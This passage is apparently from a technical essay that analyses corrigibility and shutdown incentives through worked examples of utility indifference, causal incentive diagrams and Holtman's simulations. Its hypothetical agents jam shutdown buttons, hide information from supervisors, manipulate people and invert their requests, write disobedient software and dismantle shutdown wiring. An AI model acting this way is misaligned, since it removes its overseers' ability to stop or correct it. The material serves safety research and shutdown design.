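A robot that gets a reward of 1 per parcel and nothing for shutting down jams the button, for an expected reward of 8.1. To run the test, we suppose that jamming still loses the robot one parcel, but the signal behaves as if the robot had left the button alone, so a press comes on half of all days. The expected reward is then 0.5 × 9 = 4.5. Since this differs from 8.1 and jamming is the only optimal policy, the robot has an instrumental control incentive on the signal.

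The test can also find an incentive in a robot that leaves its button alone. Suppose the designers add a fixed shutdown reward of 9. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 9 = 9.5, and jamming it or provoking the supervisor is worth 9, so the robot leaves it alone. But if the robot left the button alone and the signal still behaved as if the button were jammed, the expected reward would be 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 9 = 9.9. The robot would therefore gain if the button were pressed less often, and it refrains from jamming only because jamming would lose it a parcel. Soares and colleagues wanted to avoid this situation when they rejected penalties for blocking the button. Among fixed shutdown rewards, only one of exactly 10 removes the incentive.

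### Applying it to a utility-indifferent agent

The utility-indifferent robot receives RS + f after a press. With RS = 5, its best choice is to leave the button alone, which makes the compensating term f equal to 5 and gives an expected reward of 10. For the test, f stays at 5 because it depends on the robot's actual decision. If the signal behaves as if the robot had jammed the button, the expected reward is 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (5 + 5) = 10. If it behaves as if the robot had provoked the supervisor, the expected reward is 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (5 + 5) = 10. Both equal the original 10, so the robot has no instrumental control incentive on the signal, even though the path through H is still in the diagram.

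The same cancellation happens with any numbers, on one condition. Let a be the average normal reward after the agent's chosen decision and s the average shutdown reward, and suppose that neither average depends on whether a press comes. Then f = a − s, and for any alternative decision d

E[R_{H_d}] = P(H_d = 1) × a + P(H_d = 0) × (s + a − s) = a

The condition is that nothing else links the signal to the reward. In this example, the supervisor is equally likely to press the button whether the robot would have sorted many parcels that day or few. If this condition fails, changing the signal can also change which days count towards the average, and the two halves of the sum no longer balance.

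### The coin and the arm

Soares and colleagues' coin-toss counterexample violates this condition. An agent is waiting for a coin toss that will give it a normal reward of 10 for heads and 0 for tails. It can watch the toss, or first build a small arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. It learns at the same moment how the coin landed and whether the button is pressed.

According to their Theorem 4, the agent ranks its options by the normal reward it expects given that the button is not pressed. If it only watches, the absence of a press gives no information about the coin, so the expected reward is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so the expected reward is 10. The agent therefore builds the arm, as if committing to press the button after tails could prevent the coin from landing tails.

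To run the test we also need the chance that a person presses the button, which the original example leaves open. Suppose it is 0.2 whatever the result of the toss, and that the shutdown reward is 0. H = 0 then covers a press by either the person or the arm. The compensating term is 5 for watching and 10 for building the arm, and there are four possible cases:

| Coin and person | Probability | Watch | Build the arm | Arm built, signal as without it |
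|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, no request | 0.4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Heads, request | 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Tails, no request | 0.4 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Tails, request | 0.1 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| Expected reward | | 5 | 10 | 6 |

The last column shows the nested counterfactual, in which the agent has built the arm and so keeps the compensating term of 10, but the signal depends only on the person. The expected reward falls from 10 to 6, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the shutdown signal. The difference comes entirely from the third row, where the arm replaces a reward of 0 with compensation of 10.

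With the arm, the agent shuts down in 60% of cases instead of 20%, but it doesn't win any more coin tosses. In both columns, the normal reward it collects averages 0.4 × 10 = 4, and the rest is compensation.

The agent can gain from controlling the button without raising the overall chance of shutdown. For example, a device could cancel every press after heads and cause a press 40% of the time after tails. The overall chance of a press would still be 0.2. But the coin would have landed heads in 62.5% of the cases with no press, so the device is worth 6.25 to the agent, against 5 for watching. Under Theorem 4 the agent won't give up utility to change how often the button is pressed, but it may still try to change the circumstances in which it is pressed.

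The behaviour gets worse when the prize is less likely. If the coin lands heads only one time in a hundred, watching is worth 0.1 while building the arm is still worth 10, so the agent builds the arm and shuts down 99.2% of the time. Soares and colleagues warn that an agent like this could take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown in all but the best outcomes. If it couldn't reach the button, it might commit to doing damage after any disappointing result so that its programmers would press it.

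An indifferent agent can also have an incentive to hide information from the people in charge. Suppose good and damaged deliveries are equally common, and the robot can sort 10 parcels from a good one and 2 from a damaged one. The warehouse supervisor stops the robot on 90% of days with a good delivery, so that trainees can practise on the parcels, and on 10% of days with a damaged one. On days when the supervisor doesn't press the button, the robot can expect to sort only 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 parcels. If the robot covers the deliveries so that the supervisor can't tell them apart, and the supervisor then presses the button on half of all days regardless, the expected number on days without a press rises to 6. An indifferent robot therefore hides the deliveries. Soares and colleagues describe the general case, in which an agent expects people to shut it down after good news and so has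 an incentive to change those people.

All these cases depend on the difference between conditioning and intervening. With the arm built, the agent's expected normal reward is

E[RN | H = 1] = 10
E[RN | do(H = 1)] = 5

An unpressed button is evidence that the coin landed heads, but holding the button up doesn't affect the coin. If the agent only watches, both figures are 5, so a designer who tested the formula only on that case would see no difference between them. Soares and colleagues compare the agent's behaviour to evidential decision theory, which recommends the action you would be most pleased to learn you had taken. The philosopher David Lewis criticised that theory as "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem, and causal indifference later applied that idea.

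### The published claim about indifference

These results seem to contradict the literature. Carey and Everitt write that earlier work has shown that indifference methods remove the instrumental control incentive on the human's instruction. Beside a diagram, they explain that utility-indifferent and causally indifferent agents "imagine that D1 does not influence H" and so have no incentive to control H.

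In that diagram, the real signal, H, still depends on the first decision, D1, but the reward depends instead on an imagined signal, h′, which has its own copies of the second decision and the shutdown event. For utility indifference, Carey and Everitt set h′ to 1. No path runs from D1 through H to the reward, so the path criterion rules out an incentive to control H.

But setting the signal to 1 is an intervention, whereas the paper's algorithm for utility indifference conditions on H = 1. The text beside the algorithm also describes the agent as pursuing a conditional expectation at D1. The reward in the algorithm takes the real signal as an input, which restores the path. So the paper contains two different models of utility indifference. They give the same result for the robot that can only jam its button or provoke its supervisor, but different results for the arm.

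A third version of the design, Armstrong's original proposal, gives a different result because its correction compares only worlds with the same history up to a protected chance event. Soares and colleagues mention in a footnote that with more than one round of observations, f would need separate terms for every partial history. If the coin lands before the signal arrives, f can then depend on the toss. It is 10 after heads and 0 after tails, provided the arm occasionally fails, so that there are some cases of tails without a press to average over. The agent then no longer gains anything by pressing the button after tails.

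| How the reward treats the signal | Watch | Build the arm | Arm built, signal as without it | Incentive on H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on no press, with f fixed by the first decision | 5 | 10 | 6 | Yes |
| Conditions on no press, with f computed after the coin lands | 5 | 5 | 5 | No |
| Sets the signal to 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | No |

Indifference therefore removes the control incentive in the model shown in Carey and Everitt's diagram, but under the 2015 formula it does so only when the signal gives no information about the rewards beyond what the first decision already determines. Computing f later helps with a coin toss whose result is visible before the signal, but it would not help if the person at the button knew something about the agent's prospects that the calculation of f left out. The second case seems more common, since people tend to press a shutdown button because they have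 noticed something.

The discrepancy doesn't undermine Carey and Everitt's formal guarantee for utility indifference, because they state it in terms of the conditional expectation and assume that an agent maximising that expectation will leave the human ready to ask for shutdown whenever shutdown is needed. A designer would have to check that assumption separately for an agent that can build an arm or cover the deliveries.

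### Incentive and intent

Carey and Everitt also cite the computer scientist Joseph Halpern and the cognitive scientist Max Kleiman-Weiner for the claim that indifference removes any *intent* to influence the instruction. Their 2018 definition of intent, which Carey restates in his thesis, compares the policy an agent chose with a worse alternative. The agent intended to influence a variable if the alternative would do at least as well as the chosen policy once that variable was guaranteed to turn out as it does under the chosen policy. Intent matters for assigning blame, where we want to know why an agent acted as it did.

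The plain maximiser jams its button when it could leave the button alone. If the signal were the one that jamming produces, leaving the button alone would be worth 0.9 × 10 = 9, more than the 8.1 the robot gets by jamming, so the robot intended to influence the signal.

Carey also defines subtractive intent, which tests in the opposite direction. We keep the chosen policy but remove its effect on the variable, then check whether it does no better than the alternative. Jamming without its effect on the signal is worth 4.5, less than the 5 the robot would get by leaving the button alone, so the robot has subtractive intent as well. This test is closer to an instrumental control incentive, since both start from the optimal policy and remove something. But any change in expected reward is enough for an incentive, whereas subtractive intent requires a loss that wipes out the policy's whole advantage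 over the alternative.

In the example of the coin and the arm, watching the toss with the signal that the arm produces would be worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7, which is less than 10. Building the arm without its effect on the signal would be worth 6, which is still more than 5. By both tests, the agent did not intend to influence the signal alone, even though it has an instrumental control incentive on it. This is because the arm also raises the compensating term from 5 to 10, and neither effect alone accounts for the arm's whole advantage.

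Both definitions of intent allow for this by using a smallest set of variables that together make up the difference, and every variable in such a set counts as intended. If the diagram has a separate node for the compensating term, the signal and the term form such a set, so the agent intended to influence both. If the term is only part of the reward function, as in the eight-node diagram, no such set contains the signal, because the reward node suffices by itself. The agent's behavior, its payoff and the result for the instrumental control incentive are the same in both diagrams. A designer who wants to know whether an indifferent agent would gain by controlling the signal should therefore test for the incentive, which doesn't depend on whether the term has its own node.

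Intent also depends on what the agent believes, while Carey defines the incentive in terms of how the world actually works. A robot that waves at its shutdown button because it wrongly believes this will jam the button intends to control the signal, but has no instrumental control incentive on it. The same path criterion applies to both intent and incentive. If no path runs from the decision through the signal to the reward, the agent has no incentive to control the signal, and it has no intent to do so if it believes the diagram is correct.

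## Testing for an incentive to respond to the shutdown signal

An agent with no incentive to control its shutdown signal may still ignore it. The chatbot rewarded for running, for example, gains nothing by influencing a person's shutdown request, because it keeps talking either way. To find out whether an agent would act on a request, we have to look at D2, the decision it makes after the signal arrives.

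### What seeing the signal is worth

*Value of information* is how much an agent gains by seeing a variable before it decides. It equals the highest expected reward the agent can reach with an information link from the variable to the decision, minus the highest it can reach without that link. An observation is *material* if the agent already has the link and would lose expected reward without it. An agent has a *response incentive* on a variable if, under every optimal policy, some change to that variable would change its decision.

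Suppose there is a 0.2 probability that a supervisor asks a warehouse robot to shut down. Without a request, the robot gets a normal reward of 10 for continuing and 0 for stopping. After a request, it gets a shutdown reward of 0 for stopping and −100 for continuing. (Carey and Everitt also use a shutdown reward that only penalizes failing to stop.) For now, the robot's reward includes no compensating term.

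| Policy at D2 | No request (0.8) | Request (0.2) | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always continue | 10 | −100 | −12 |
| Always stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stop only on request | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Continue only on request | 0 | −100 | −20 |

If the robot can't see the signal, the last two policies are unavailable and its best option is to always stop, for a reward of 0. If it can see the signal, it stops only on request and expects a reward of 8. The value of information is therefore 8, and the signal is material. The robot also has a response incentive on the signal, because its decision under the only optimal policy changes with the signal.

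Value of information and response incentives don't always occur together. Carey and colleagues give the example of a pilot whose altitude sensors are irreparably broken. Knowing the altitude would be valuable, but the pilot can't respond to it. The reverse happens when a variable affects the decision through something else the agent sees. Suppose the supervisor presses the button exactly when she wants the robot to stop, and the robot's reward depends on the button but not on her wishes. Once the robot has seen the button, learning her wishes has no value to it. It still has a response incentive on them, because if she wanted something different, the button would be in a different position and the robot would make a different decision.

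### Finding a response incentive from the arrows

As with control, we can do part of the test without numbers. An observation can't help an agent if it adds nothing to what the agent already knows about its reward. We can check this using *d-separation*, a rule for reading independence from a causal diagram. We trace every path between the observation and the reward, ignoring which way the arrows point, and look for a node that blocks it. A node B blocks a path in either of two cases:

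- B is in the middle of a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C), and we know B.
- B is a collider (A → B ← C), and we know neither B nor anything downstream of it.

The less obvious rule is that knowing the value of a collider opens the path through it. For example, the robot's behaviour and the state of the day's delivery both affect whether the supervisor presses the button. Learning about one normally gives us no information about the other. But if we know that she pressed the button and then learn that the robot had behaved well, a damaged delivery becomes a more likely explanation.

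If what we know blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are independent given that knowledge in every model with those arrows. Carey uses this to test for response incentives in three steps:

1. For each observation, check whether the decision and the agent's other observations d-separate it from every reward node downstream of the decision.
2. If they do, delete the information link from that observation.
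3. In what remains of the diagram, look for a directed path from the variable of interest to the decision.

If there is no such path, the agent has no response incentive on the variable, whatever the functions and probabilities. If there is such a path, the agent has the incentive in at least one model with those arrows.

Carey applies the procedure to a university that predicts its applicants' grades from their gender and high school. In his diagram, race affects which school a student attends, the school affects the student's education, and education affects grades. Gender has no effect on grades. The school and the prediction d-separate gender from the accuracy of the prediction, so we delete the link from gender to the prediction. The link from the school stays, which leaves a path from race through the school to the prediction. An accurate predictor may therefore have an incentive to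 respond to race, even though race is not one of its inputs.

An open path allows an observation to change the probabilities of different rewards, but the observation may be useless because the same decision could be best in every case. Everitt and colleagues proved that the criterion is still complete for diagrams with one decision, meaning that for every link it doesn't let us delete, there is a model in which the agent gains from having that link.

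We can show from the arrows alone that the chatbot rewarded for running has no incentive to respond to a person's request. The chatbot's decision to stop or carry on is among the known variables, so it blocks most paths from the request to the reward. The only other path runs from the request back to the person's values, on to their utility, and then back through the shutdown event to the reward. The person's utility is a collider on this path and the chatbot doesn't observe it, so this path is blocked too. We can therefore delete the link from the request to the decision, which leaves no directed path from the request to the reward.

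The result is different for the robot. With the robot's policy for D1 fixed, the signal still has a direct arrow to the reward, so no node can block the path. The information link from H to D2 therefore stays, and this link is the directed path needed for a response incentive. The arrows allow such an incentive, and by the numbers in the table, the robot has one.

If the designers removed the arrow from H to the reward, the robot's reward would depend only on parcels. One open path would remain, through the state of the delivery, so the robot might still use a press as evidence about the parcels. For example, it might conclude that the delivery was damaged and switch to a slower way of sorting.

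### Why the compensating term doesn't affect the second decision

A utility-indifferent robot also receives the compensating term, f, after a request. Here f is 10 − 0 = 10. Stopping on request is now worth 0 + 10 = 10, and continuing is worth −100 + 10 = −90. Stopping is still better by 100, so the robot stops.

This follows from Theorem 3 of Soares and colleagues, because f is a constant by the time the robot makes its second decision, so its size doesn't affect that decision. (Carey and Everitt cite Theorem 3 for a result about the first decision, but the 2015 paper proves that result as Theorems 4 and 5.) The value of seeing the signal doesn't change either, because the compensating term adds 0.2 × 10 = 2 to the value of every policy in the table. The best policy that uses the signal is worth 10, and the best that can't use it is worth 2.

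The robot's incentive to respond to the signal depends on designers computing f without looking at the second decision. Suppose they instead topped up the shutdown reward the robot received so that its total was always 10. After a request, stopping would give it 0 + 10 and continuing would give it −100 + 110. It would have no reason to stop, and seeing the signal would have no value, because a robot that always continued would also get 10.

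### When the signal is unclear

Theorem 3 covers an agent that can see whether someone has pressed the button. Carey and Everitt allow the signal to reach D2 less directly, in which case the agent weighs the normal and shutdown rewards by how likely it thinks a request is. Let q be the probability, given what the robot sees, that the supervisor has requested shutdown. Then

value of continuing = (1 − q) × 10 − q × 100 + q × f
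value of stopping = q × f

The compensating term again cancels. The robot stops if q is more than 10/110, or about 9%.

Suppose the robot reads the signal from a display that is right 95% of the time. When the display shows no request, the probability of a request is 0.01/0.77, or 1.3%, so the robot continues. When the display shows a request, the probability is 0.19/0.23, or 83%, so it stops. Without the compensating term, its expected reward is 0.76 × 10 − 0.01 × 100 = 6.6. The display is material and the robot has a response incentive on the shutdown signal, but the robot keeps working after one request in 20.

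If the display is right only 70% of the time, the probability of a request is still 9.7% when the display shows none, so the robot always stops. The arrows in the diagram haven't changed, but the display is no longer material and the response incentive is gone.

A larger penalty doesn't make the robot respond more reliably to the 95% display. Raising the penalty to as much as 760 doesn't change its behavior, and above that it never works. The designers need a more accurate display to get a robot that works when allowed and stops when asked.

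### Why the test doesn't apply to the first decision

The shutdown signal H is downstream of the decision D1, so an information link from H to D1 would create a loop. Everitt and colleagues define value of information only for variables that aren't downstream of the decision. Therefore, no agent can have a response incentive on the shutdown signal at D1, whatever reward its designers choose.

The robot can respond at D1 to something that predicts a press. For instance, if it can see that the delivery is damaged, it may act differently because a press has become more likely. But it is responding to the damage, and would act the same way whether or not the press came.

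An agent can also prepare for a signal it hasn't seen. Suppose two robots build helper machines at D1, but only one connects its helpers to the stop command. When the supervisor presses the button, both robots respond in the same way at D2 by deciding to stop and sending the command, but the unconnected helpers keep running. A response incentive at D2 therefore doesn't show whether the agent gained by preparing at D1.

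### Responding and obeying

Even at D2, an agent can respond to every instruction without following any of them. Carey and Everitt show this with their chatbot, which can reverse a person's request by manipulating them. A *respect-obey* policy does what the person asks without manipulating them, while a *manipulate-invert* policy manipulates the person and then does the opposite of what they ask.

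| Policy | Person values the conversation | Person doesn't value it | Someone else enters a stop request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect-obey | No request, chatbot runs | Stop request, chatbot stops | Chatbot stops |
| Manipulate-invert | Stop request, chatbot runs | No request, chatbot stops | Chatbot runs |

Both policies give the person an expected utility of 0.5, the highest possible in this model. Under cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, where the agent tries to maximise the person's utility, the chatbot would therefore have no reason to prefer either policy. Carey and Everitt also count manipulate-invert as "shutdown aligned", because the chatbot still stops whenever stopping is better for the person.

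The response test doesn't distinguish them either. Suppose the person's utility is the reward. If we fix the first decision as no manipulation, the chatbot's best second decision is to follow the request. If we fix it as manipulation, the best second decision is to reverse the request. In both cases, the chatbot's best policy without seeing the request has an expected utility of 0, and seeing the request raises that to 0.5, so the chatbot has a response incentive on the request.

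What we want from a shutdown signal is *obedience*, which Carey and Everitt define as

P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1

In words, an agent is obedient if it and all its subagents are certain to stop when we intervene to set the signal to a shutdown request. Because the definition uses the shutdown event S, an agent that decides to stop but leaves its subagents running is not obedient. The definition also specifies which way the agent must respond. The probability of shutdown under this intervention is 1 for respect-obey and 0 for manipulate-invert. For the robot with the 95% display, it is 0.95 if nothing else goes wrong.

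Carey links the two concepts by describing obedience as a requirement to respond to any shutdown instruction. That description fits an agent that works when nobody asks it to stop. But the robot with the 70% display never runs, so it is perfectly obedient by the formal definition, provided that its decision to stop takes effect. Yet it has no response incentive. Neither responding nor obeying therefore guarantees the other, so a designer has to check for both.

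### Requests that never arise

Carey and Everitt also define a weaker version, obedience *on distribution*:

P(S ≠ 0, H = 0) = 0

This version requires only that the agent stops whenever a shutdown request actually occurs. Manipulate-invert also fails this version, because half the time the person asks the chatbot to stop and it carries on. But a robot passes if it jams its button so that no request ever gets through, regardless of what it would do if one did.

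A robot that leaves its button alone can pass the weak test and fail the strong one. Suppose half of all deliveries arrive damaged, and the robot can see which ones. The supervisor requests shutdown on 40% of days with a damaged delivery and never on days with a good one, so the overall probability of a request is still 0.2. The robot could stop on every request, or it could stop only when a request comes with a damaged delivery. Since requests never come with a good delivery, both policies have the same expected reward, and both are optimal and obedient on distribution. But if we set the signal to a request regardless of the delivery, a robot following the second policy stops only half the time.

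This is why Carey and Everitt's guarantee for utility indifference covers only the weaker version. Their algorithm picks a policy with the highest expected reward, and a situation with probability zero has no effect on that reward. They require every instruction to have some chance of occurring, but the supervisor's requests meet that condition because they occur on one day in five. The 2015 agent would stop on a good day too, because Soares and colleagues have it choose the best second decision separately after each possible observation, including observations it never expects to make.

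Carey and Everitt insist on the stronger version because people can change what they ask for. The supervisor may have no reason to stop the robot until someone catches a sleeve in the conveyor belt. The robot's model gave that request a probability of zero, and its reward did not determine how it should respond.

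## Testing for an incentive to keep the shutdown channel working

An agent that always decides to stop when asked may still keep running, because its decision takes effect only through a working shutdown channel, K. The agent usually has to build or maintain this channel at D1, before it knows whether a request will come.

The causal framework from Everitt and colleagues defines value of information, value of control, response incentives and instrumental control incentives, but has no separate test for an incentive to preserve something. The analyst has to add a variable K to the diagram, with K = 1 when the shutdown channel works, and ask how much normal reward the agent would give up to keep K = 1. If it would give up none, the channel will decay, since maintenance nearly always takes some time or material.

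### The heavy machinery

Soares and colleagues describe an agent that, at the start of a construction project, will write the software that controls all the heavy machinery. It can make the machines stop safely when someone presses the shutdown button, but this takes extra time and computing power. A utility-indifferent agent will not use even slightly more time or computing power for this, however severely the shutdown reward punishes it for machines that keep running.

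Their Theorem 6 compares two first decisions, a and b. Let vN be the normal reward the agent expects if no press comes, and vS the shutdown reward it expects if one does. Suppose a leaves the machines unstoppable and b makes them obey, with

ε = vN(a) − vN(b) > 0
δ = vS(b) − vS(a) > 0

The agent prefers a, no matter how small ε is or how large δ is, because by Theorem 4 it ranks its first decisions by vN alone.

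Suppose a request comes with probability 0.2 whichever software the agent writes. Software that ignores shutdown gives a normal reward (RN) of 10 and a shutdown reward (RS) of −100. Obedient software gives 9 and 0. The table compares utility indifference with a plain mixture, which gives RN without a request and RS after one, with no compensating term.

| Software | RN | RS | f | Plain mixture | Utility indifference |
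|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores shutdown | 10 | −100 | 110 | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 100 = −12 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100 + 110) = 10 |
| Obeys shutdown | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × 0 = 7.2 | 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (0 + 9) = 9 |

The agent with the plain mixture writes obedient software, and would do so even if its normal reward for this were −14 instead of 9. The indifferent agent won't give up any reward to write obedient software. Raising the penalty from 100 to 100,000 doesn't change this, because f rises to 100,010 and the disobedient software is still worth 10. Even if obedience reduced the reward by only 0.001, the agent would compare 10 with 9.999 and still write the disobedient software.

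The plain mixture has the opposite fault. Its agent would give up as much as 2.8 units of normal reward to rule out shutdown requests, since 10 − 2.8 = 7.2. With requests ruled out, it would also gain nothing from software that obeys them.

### How the compensating term hides the loss

Disobedient software lowers the shutdown reward by 100. The compensating term subtracts the expected shutdown reward, so it rises by 100 and cancels the loss. The term also includes the normal reward that the agent expects without a request, which is 1 higher with the disobedient software. After a shutdown request, the agent therefore receives more if its machines keep running (−100 + 110 = 10) than if they stop (0 + 9 = 9).

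Soares and colleagues consider this harder to fix than the coin toss and the arm, because compensating the agent for what it loses through shutdown is central to how indifference works. They also find that two of their desiderata conflict. Before the button is pressed, the agent is supposed to behave exactly like an RN maximiser, which would take the extra unit. But it is also supposed to build only machines that obey shutdown commands, which may mean giving that unit up.

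They remark that Armstrong's version of indifference avoids this failure, though its agent still acts as if it had false beliefs and so takes bad gambles. They don't explain which feature of his version prevents it. The remark is hard to reconcile with Armstrong's admission that his AI might dismantle the button for raw materials.

### Running the control test on the channel

The diagram for a utility-indifferent agent contains the path

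D1 → K → S → R

so the arrows leave room for an instrumental control incentive on the channel. To find out whether the agent has one, we start from its best decision, which is to write the disobedient software. Its normal reward is then 10 and its compensating term is 110. We keep both of these but let the channel behave as if the agent had written obedient software. After a request, the machines now stop and the shutdown reward is 0 instead of −100. The expected reward is

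0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (0 + 110) = 30

This value differs from 10, so the agent has an instrumental control incentive on K. Yet it will not give up 1 unit to make K work.

The figure of 30 is like an insurance windfall. The agent has received 110 in compensation on the assumption that its machines would ignore a stop command, but they stop anyway. It would benefit if someone else repaired the machines, but it can't produce this windfall by writing software that obeys the command, because its compensation would then fall to 9.

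We can separate the effects of switching to obedient software by changing one thing at a time:

| Effect of switching to obedient software | Change in expected reward |
|---|---|
| Through the channel | 0.2 × 100 = +20 |
| Through the compensating term | 0.2 × (9 − 110) = −20.2 |
| Through the normal reward, when no request comes | 0.8 × (9 − 10) = −0.8 |
| Total | −1 |

The compensating term cancels the full 20 that the agent gains through the channel. The other 0.2 is the loss from obedient software, which the term carries over into the cases with a request.

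The control test detects only the first row. Carey and colleagues note that their definition is equivalent to a nonzero "natural indirect effect". This quantity comes from mediation analysis, which divides a cause's total effect among the routes it takes. An indirect effect through one variable excludes all other routes by design. This helps determine whether a reward depends on the channel, but an agent choosing its software receives the total effect.

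The mismatch is clearest when obedience doesn't reduce the normal reward. If both programs give a normal reward of 10, both are optimal. With the disobedient software, a working channel would still raise the agent's expected reward to 30. With the obedient software, f is 10, and a broken channel would lower the expected reward to 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100 + 10) = −10. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on the channel under both optimal policies, even though it doesn't care whether the channel works.

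Carey's revised test, which covers sets of variables, handles this case better. We give the compensating term its own node and test it together with K. If obeying does not reduce the reward, changing both leaves the expected reward at 10, so there is no incentive on the pair. If obeying reduces the reward by 1, the expected reward becomes 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (0 + 9) = 9.8. This still counts as an incentive under the test because 9.8 differs from 10, but changing the pair would lower the agent's expected reward, so the sign of the difference also matters.

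### Redrawing the objective

Carey and Everitt draw utility indifference differently, with a reward that depends on an imagined signal fixed at H = 1. In that imagined case nobody requests shutdown, so the agent carries on at D2. A stop requires both a working channel and a decision to stop, so the shutdown event S is 1 whether or not the channel works. We can therefore remove the arrow from K to the imagined shutdown event, which leaves no path from D1 through K to the reward.

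The control test now gives the expected result. The disobedient software is worth 10 and would still be worth 10 if the channel worked, so there is no incentive on K. The obedient software is still worth 9. This diagram leads to the same choice as the one with the compensating term, as it does whenever the signal carries no extra information about the reward, but only the diagram with the compensating term shows an incentive on the channel.

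The real signal and the real shutdown event remain in the redrawn diagram, and K still affects the human's utility through them. If the machines keep running after a request, the human bears the loss. The agent's reward is no longer connected to that loss. This is hard to see in the original diagram because the connection exists there but a second path cancels it.

A path through the channel is therefore weak evidence that an agent will look after it. A designer who traced D1 → K → S → R in the original diagram might conclude that the penalty of 100 protects the channel. To avoid this mistake, the designer should trace every path from the first decision to the reward, including the direct arrow that carries the compensating term, and compare the total expected reward with and without maintenance. It also helps to look for a simpler objective that ranks the decisions in the same way, as fixing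 the signal does here. (Causal indifference also includes an imagined case with a request, so the channel keeps its path to the reward.)

### Broken buttons

One of Soares and colleagues' four requirements for a corrigible agent is that it repair a broken shutdown button, or at least report it. Suppose a wire has come loose, so that a stop command would have no effect, and fixing it would reduce the agent's normal reward from 10 to 9.9. An indifferent agent would leave the wire loose because that gives it the higher reward. Reporting the fault to the programmers also takes time, so the same comparison applies unless reporting leaves the reward unchanged.

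Once a shutdown request arrives, and if the agent can still see it, the agent maximises the shutdown reward alone (Theorem 3), so it will repair the wire or switch off the machines by hand if it can. By then it may be too late, and a request sent along the broken wire may never reach the agent.

An agent might also dismantle the shutdown button rather than just neglect it. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), Carey points out that an agent could gain slightly by using the button's physical or computing resources for something else. If the wire is worth 0.1 to the construction project, removing it raises the agent's utility from 10 to 10.1, so the agent removes it.

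The wire now contributes to the normal reward, so the diagram has a path from K to R that remains when we fix the signal at H = 1. If the agent removed the wire but the channel behaved as if it were still there, the expected reward would fall from 10.1 to 10. The agent therefore has an instrumental control incentive on the channel, specifically to break it.

Holtman (2019) simulated this kind of choice in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. His agent runs a factory that makes petrol and electric cars, and people press a button when they want petrol production to stop. Each petrol car is worth 2 to the agent before the press and −2 after it, while an electric car is always worth 1. The agent's compensating term makes it indifferent to when the press comes. Holtman let the agent press or disable the button at one step, and varied how doing so affected production during that step. The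 agent left the button alone if production fell by 1%, had no preference if production didn't change, and either pressed or disabled the button if production rose by 1%.

Holtman concludes that designers should make interference difficult. In one of his designs, a control centre keeps sending the agent signed messages that permit it to continue using its normal reward. If the messages stop, the agent treats this as a press of the shutdown button. A broken line then causes a shutdown instead of preventing one, and the agent would have to steal or crack the signing key to disable the button. This protects the link between people and the agent, but machines that ignore the agent's own stop command would keep running.

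### Protecting the reward but not the equipment

Holtman also disputes part of the 2015 diagnosis. Soares and colleagues put the agent's reward function outside the world, where nothing can damage it, so their agent never has a reason to protect it. Holtman puts the function inside the world and shows that his agent avoids changes to its shutdown reward that would alter its behaviour, as long as there is some chance that the shutdown button will be pressed.

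That answers a worry about agents rewriting themselves, but not the heavy machinery problem, which Holtman's own simulations reproduce. In one simulation, an outside process will destroy the factory's ability to make electric cars at step 10 unless the agent prevents it at step 3 by making one car fewer. People press the button after step 6, and from then on only electric cars are worth making. The indifferent agent doesn't prevent the loss, so it makes electric cars for three steps after the press and then produces nothing.

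An agent with no compensating term does give something up for the protection, but in most steps before the button is pressed it also makes one fewer car so that it can lobby people for a delay. This is the same trade-off as between the plain mixture and utility indifference.

Holtman proposes a sixth desideratum, that the agent must have an incentive to maintain the sensors and equipment needed for a minimally successful shutdown. To create this incentive, he adds a penalty of 10,000 that applies whenever the reward an agent could achieve under RS falls below a threshold. The penalty is part of the normal reward, so it applies even before a press. With this penalty, the simulated agent gives up the car and protects the equipment. The penalty doesn't depend on when the press comes, so it gives the agent no reason to lobby.

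The heavy machinery example shows why the penalty has to be in the normal reward. Putting it there reduces the value of the disobedient software from 10 to −9,990. The compensating term can't cancel this reduction, because it carries the normal reward over to the case with a press. In the diagram, the penalty adds a path from the channel to the reward, and this path remains when H is fixed at 1.

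In this example, any penalty above 1 would be enough, and the size of the penalty determines how much the agent will give up to keep the shutdown channel working. Soares and colleagues reject the idea that an agent should preserve its ability to shut down "at all costs", because it might then use up valuable resources repeatedly checking that it could shut down. Holtman describes a similar danger with a separate penalty for changes to the reward function. If that penalty is too high, the agent may build elaborate defences against giant meteorites, or hand over two cars to anyone who makes a barely credible threat. The threshold in his shutdown penalty limits the problem somewhat, since the agent has no reason to improve its equipment once it can shut down well enough.

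### Subagents

The shutdown channel also includes obedient subagents. Holtman lets his agent build a second assembly line, run by a subagent that either obeys a stop signal or can't process one. The two subagents cost the same, and the indifferent agent has no preference between them, as in the case where obedient software is free. With the penalty added to its normal reward, the agent builds the subagent that obeys.

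Holtman also tries adding only 90% of the compensating term, so that the agent gives some weight to what happens after a press. In the heavy-machinery example, this makes the disobedient software worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−100 + 99) = 7.8 and the obedient software worth 0.8 × 9 + 0.2 × (0 + 8.1) = 8.82, so the agent writes the obedient software. But it would now give up to 1.18 units to rule out requests, compared with 2.8 under the plain mixture. His simulated agent likewise builds the obedient subagent and begins to lobby a little.

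Sometimes an indifferent agent builds obedient subagents without any such change, because being able to stop them helps with its task. Carey and Everitt specify that the agent need not preserve equipment that is *only* used during shutdown. Suppose that on one day in ten the construction agent has to halt a machine to avoid an accident that would reduce its reward by 20. Without a stop function, its expected normal reward is 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 8, which is less than the 9 it gets with obedient software, so it writes the obedient software for the sake of the project.

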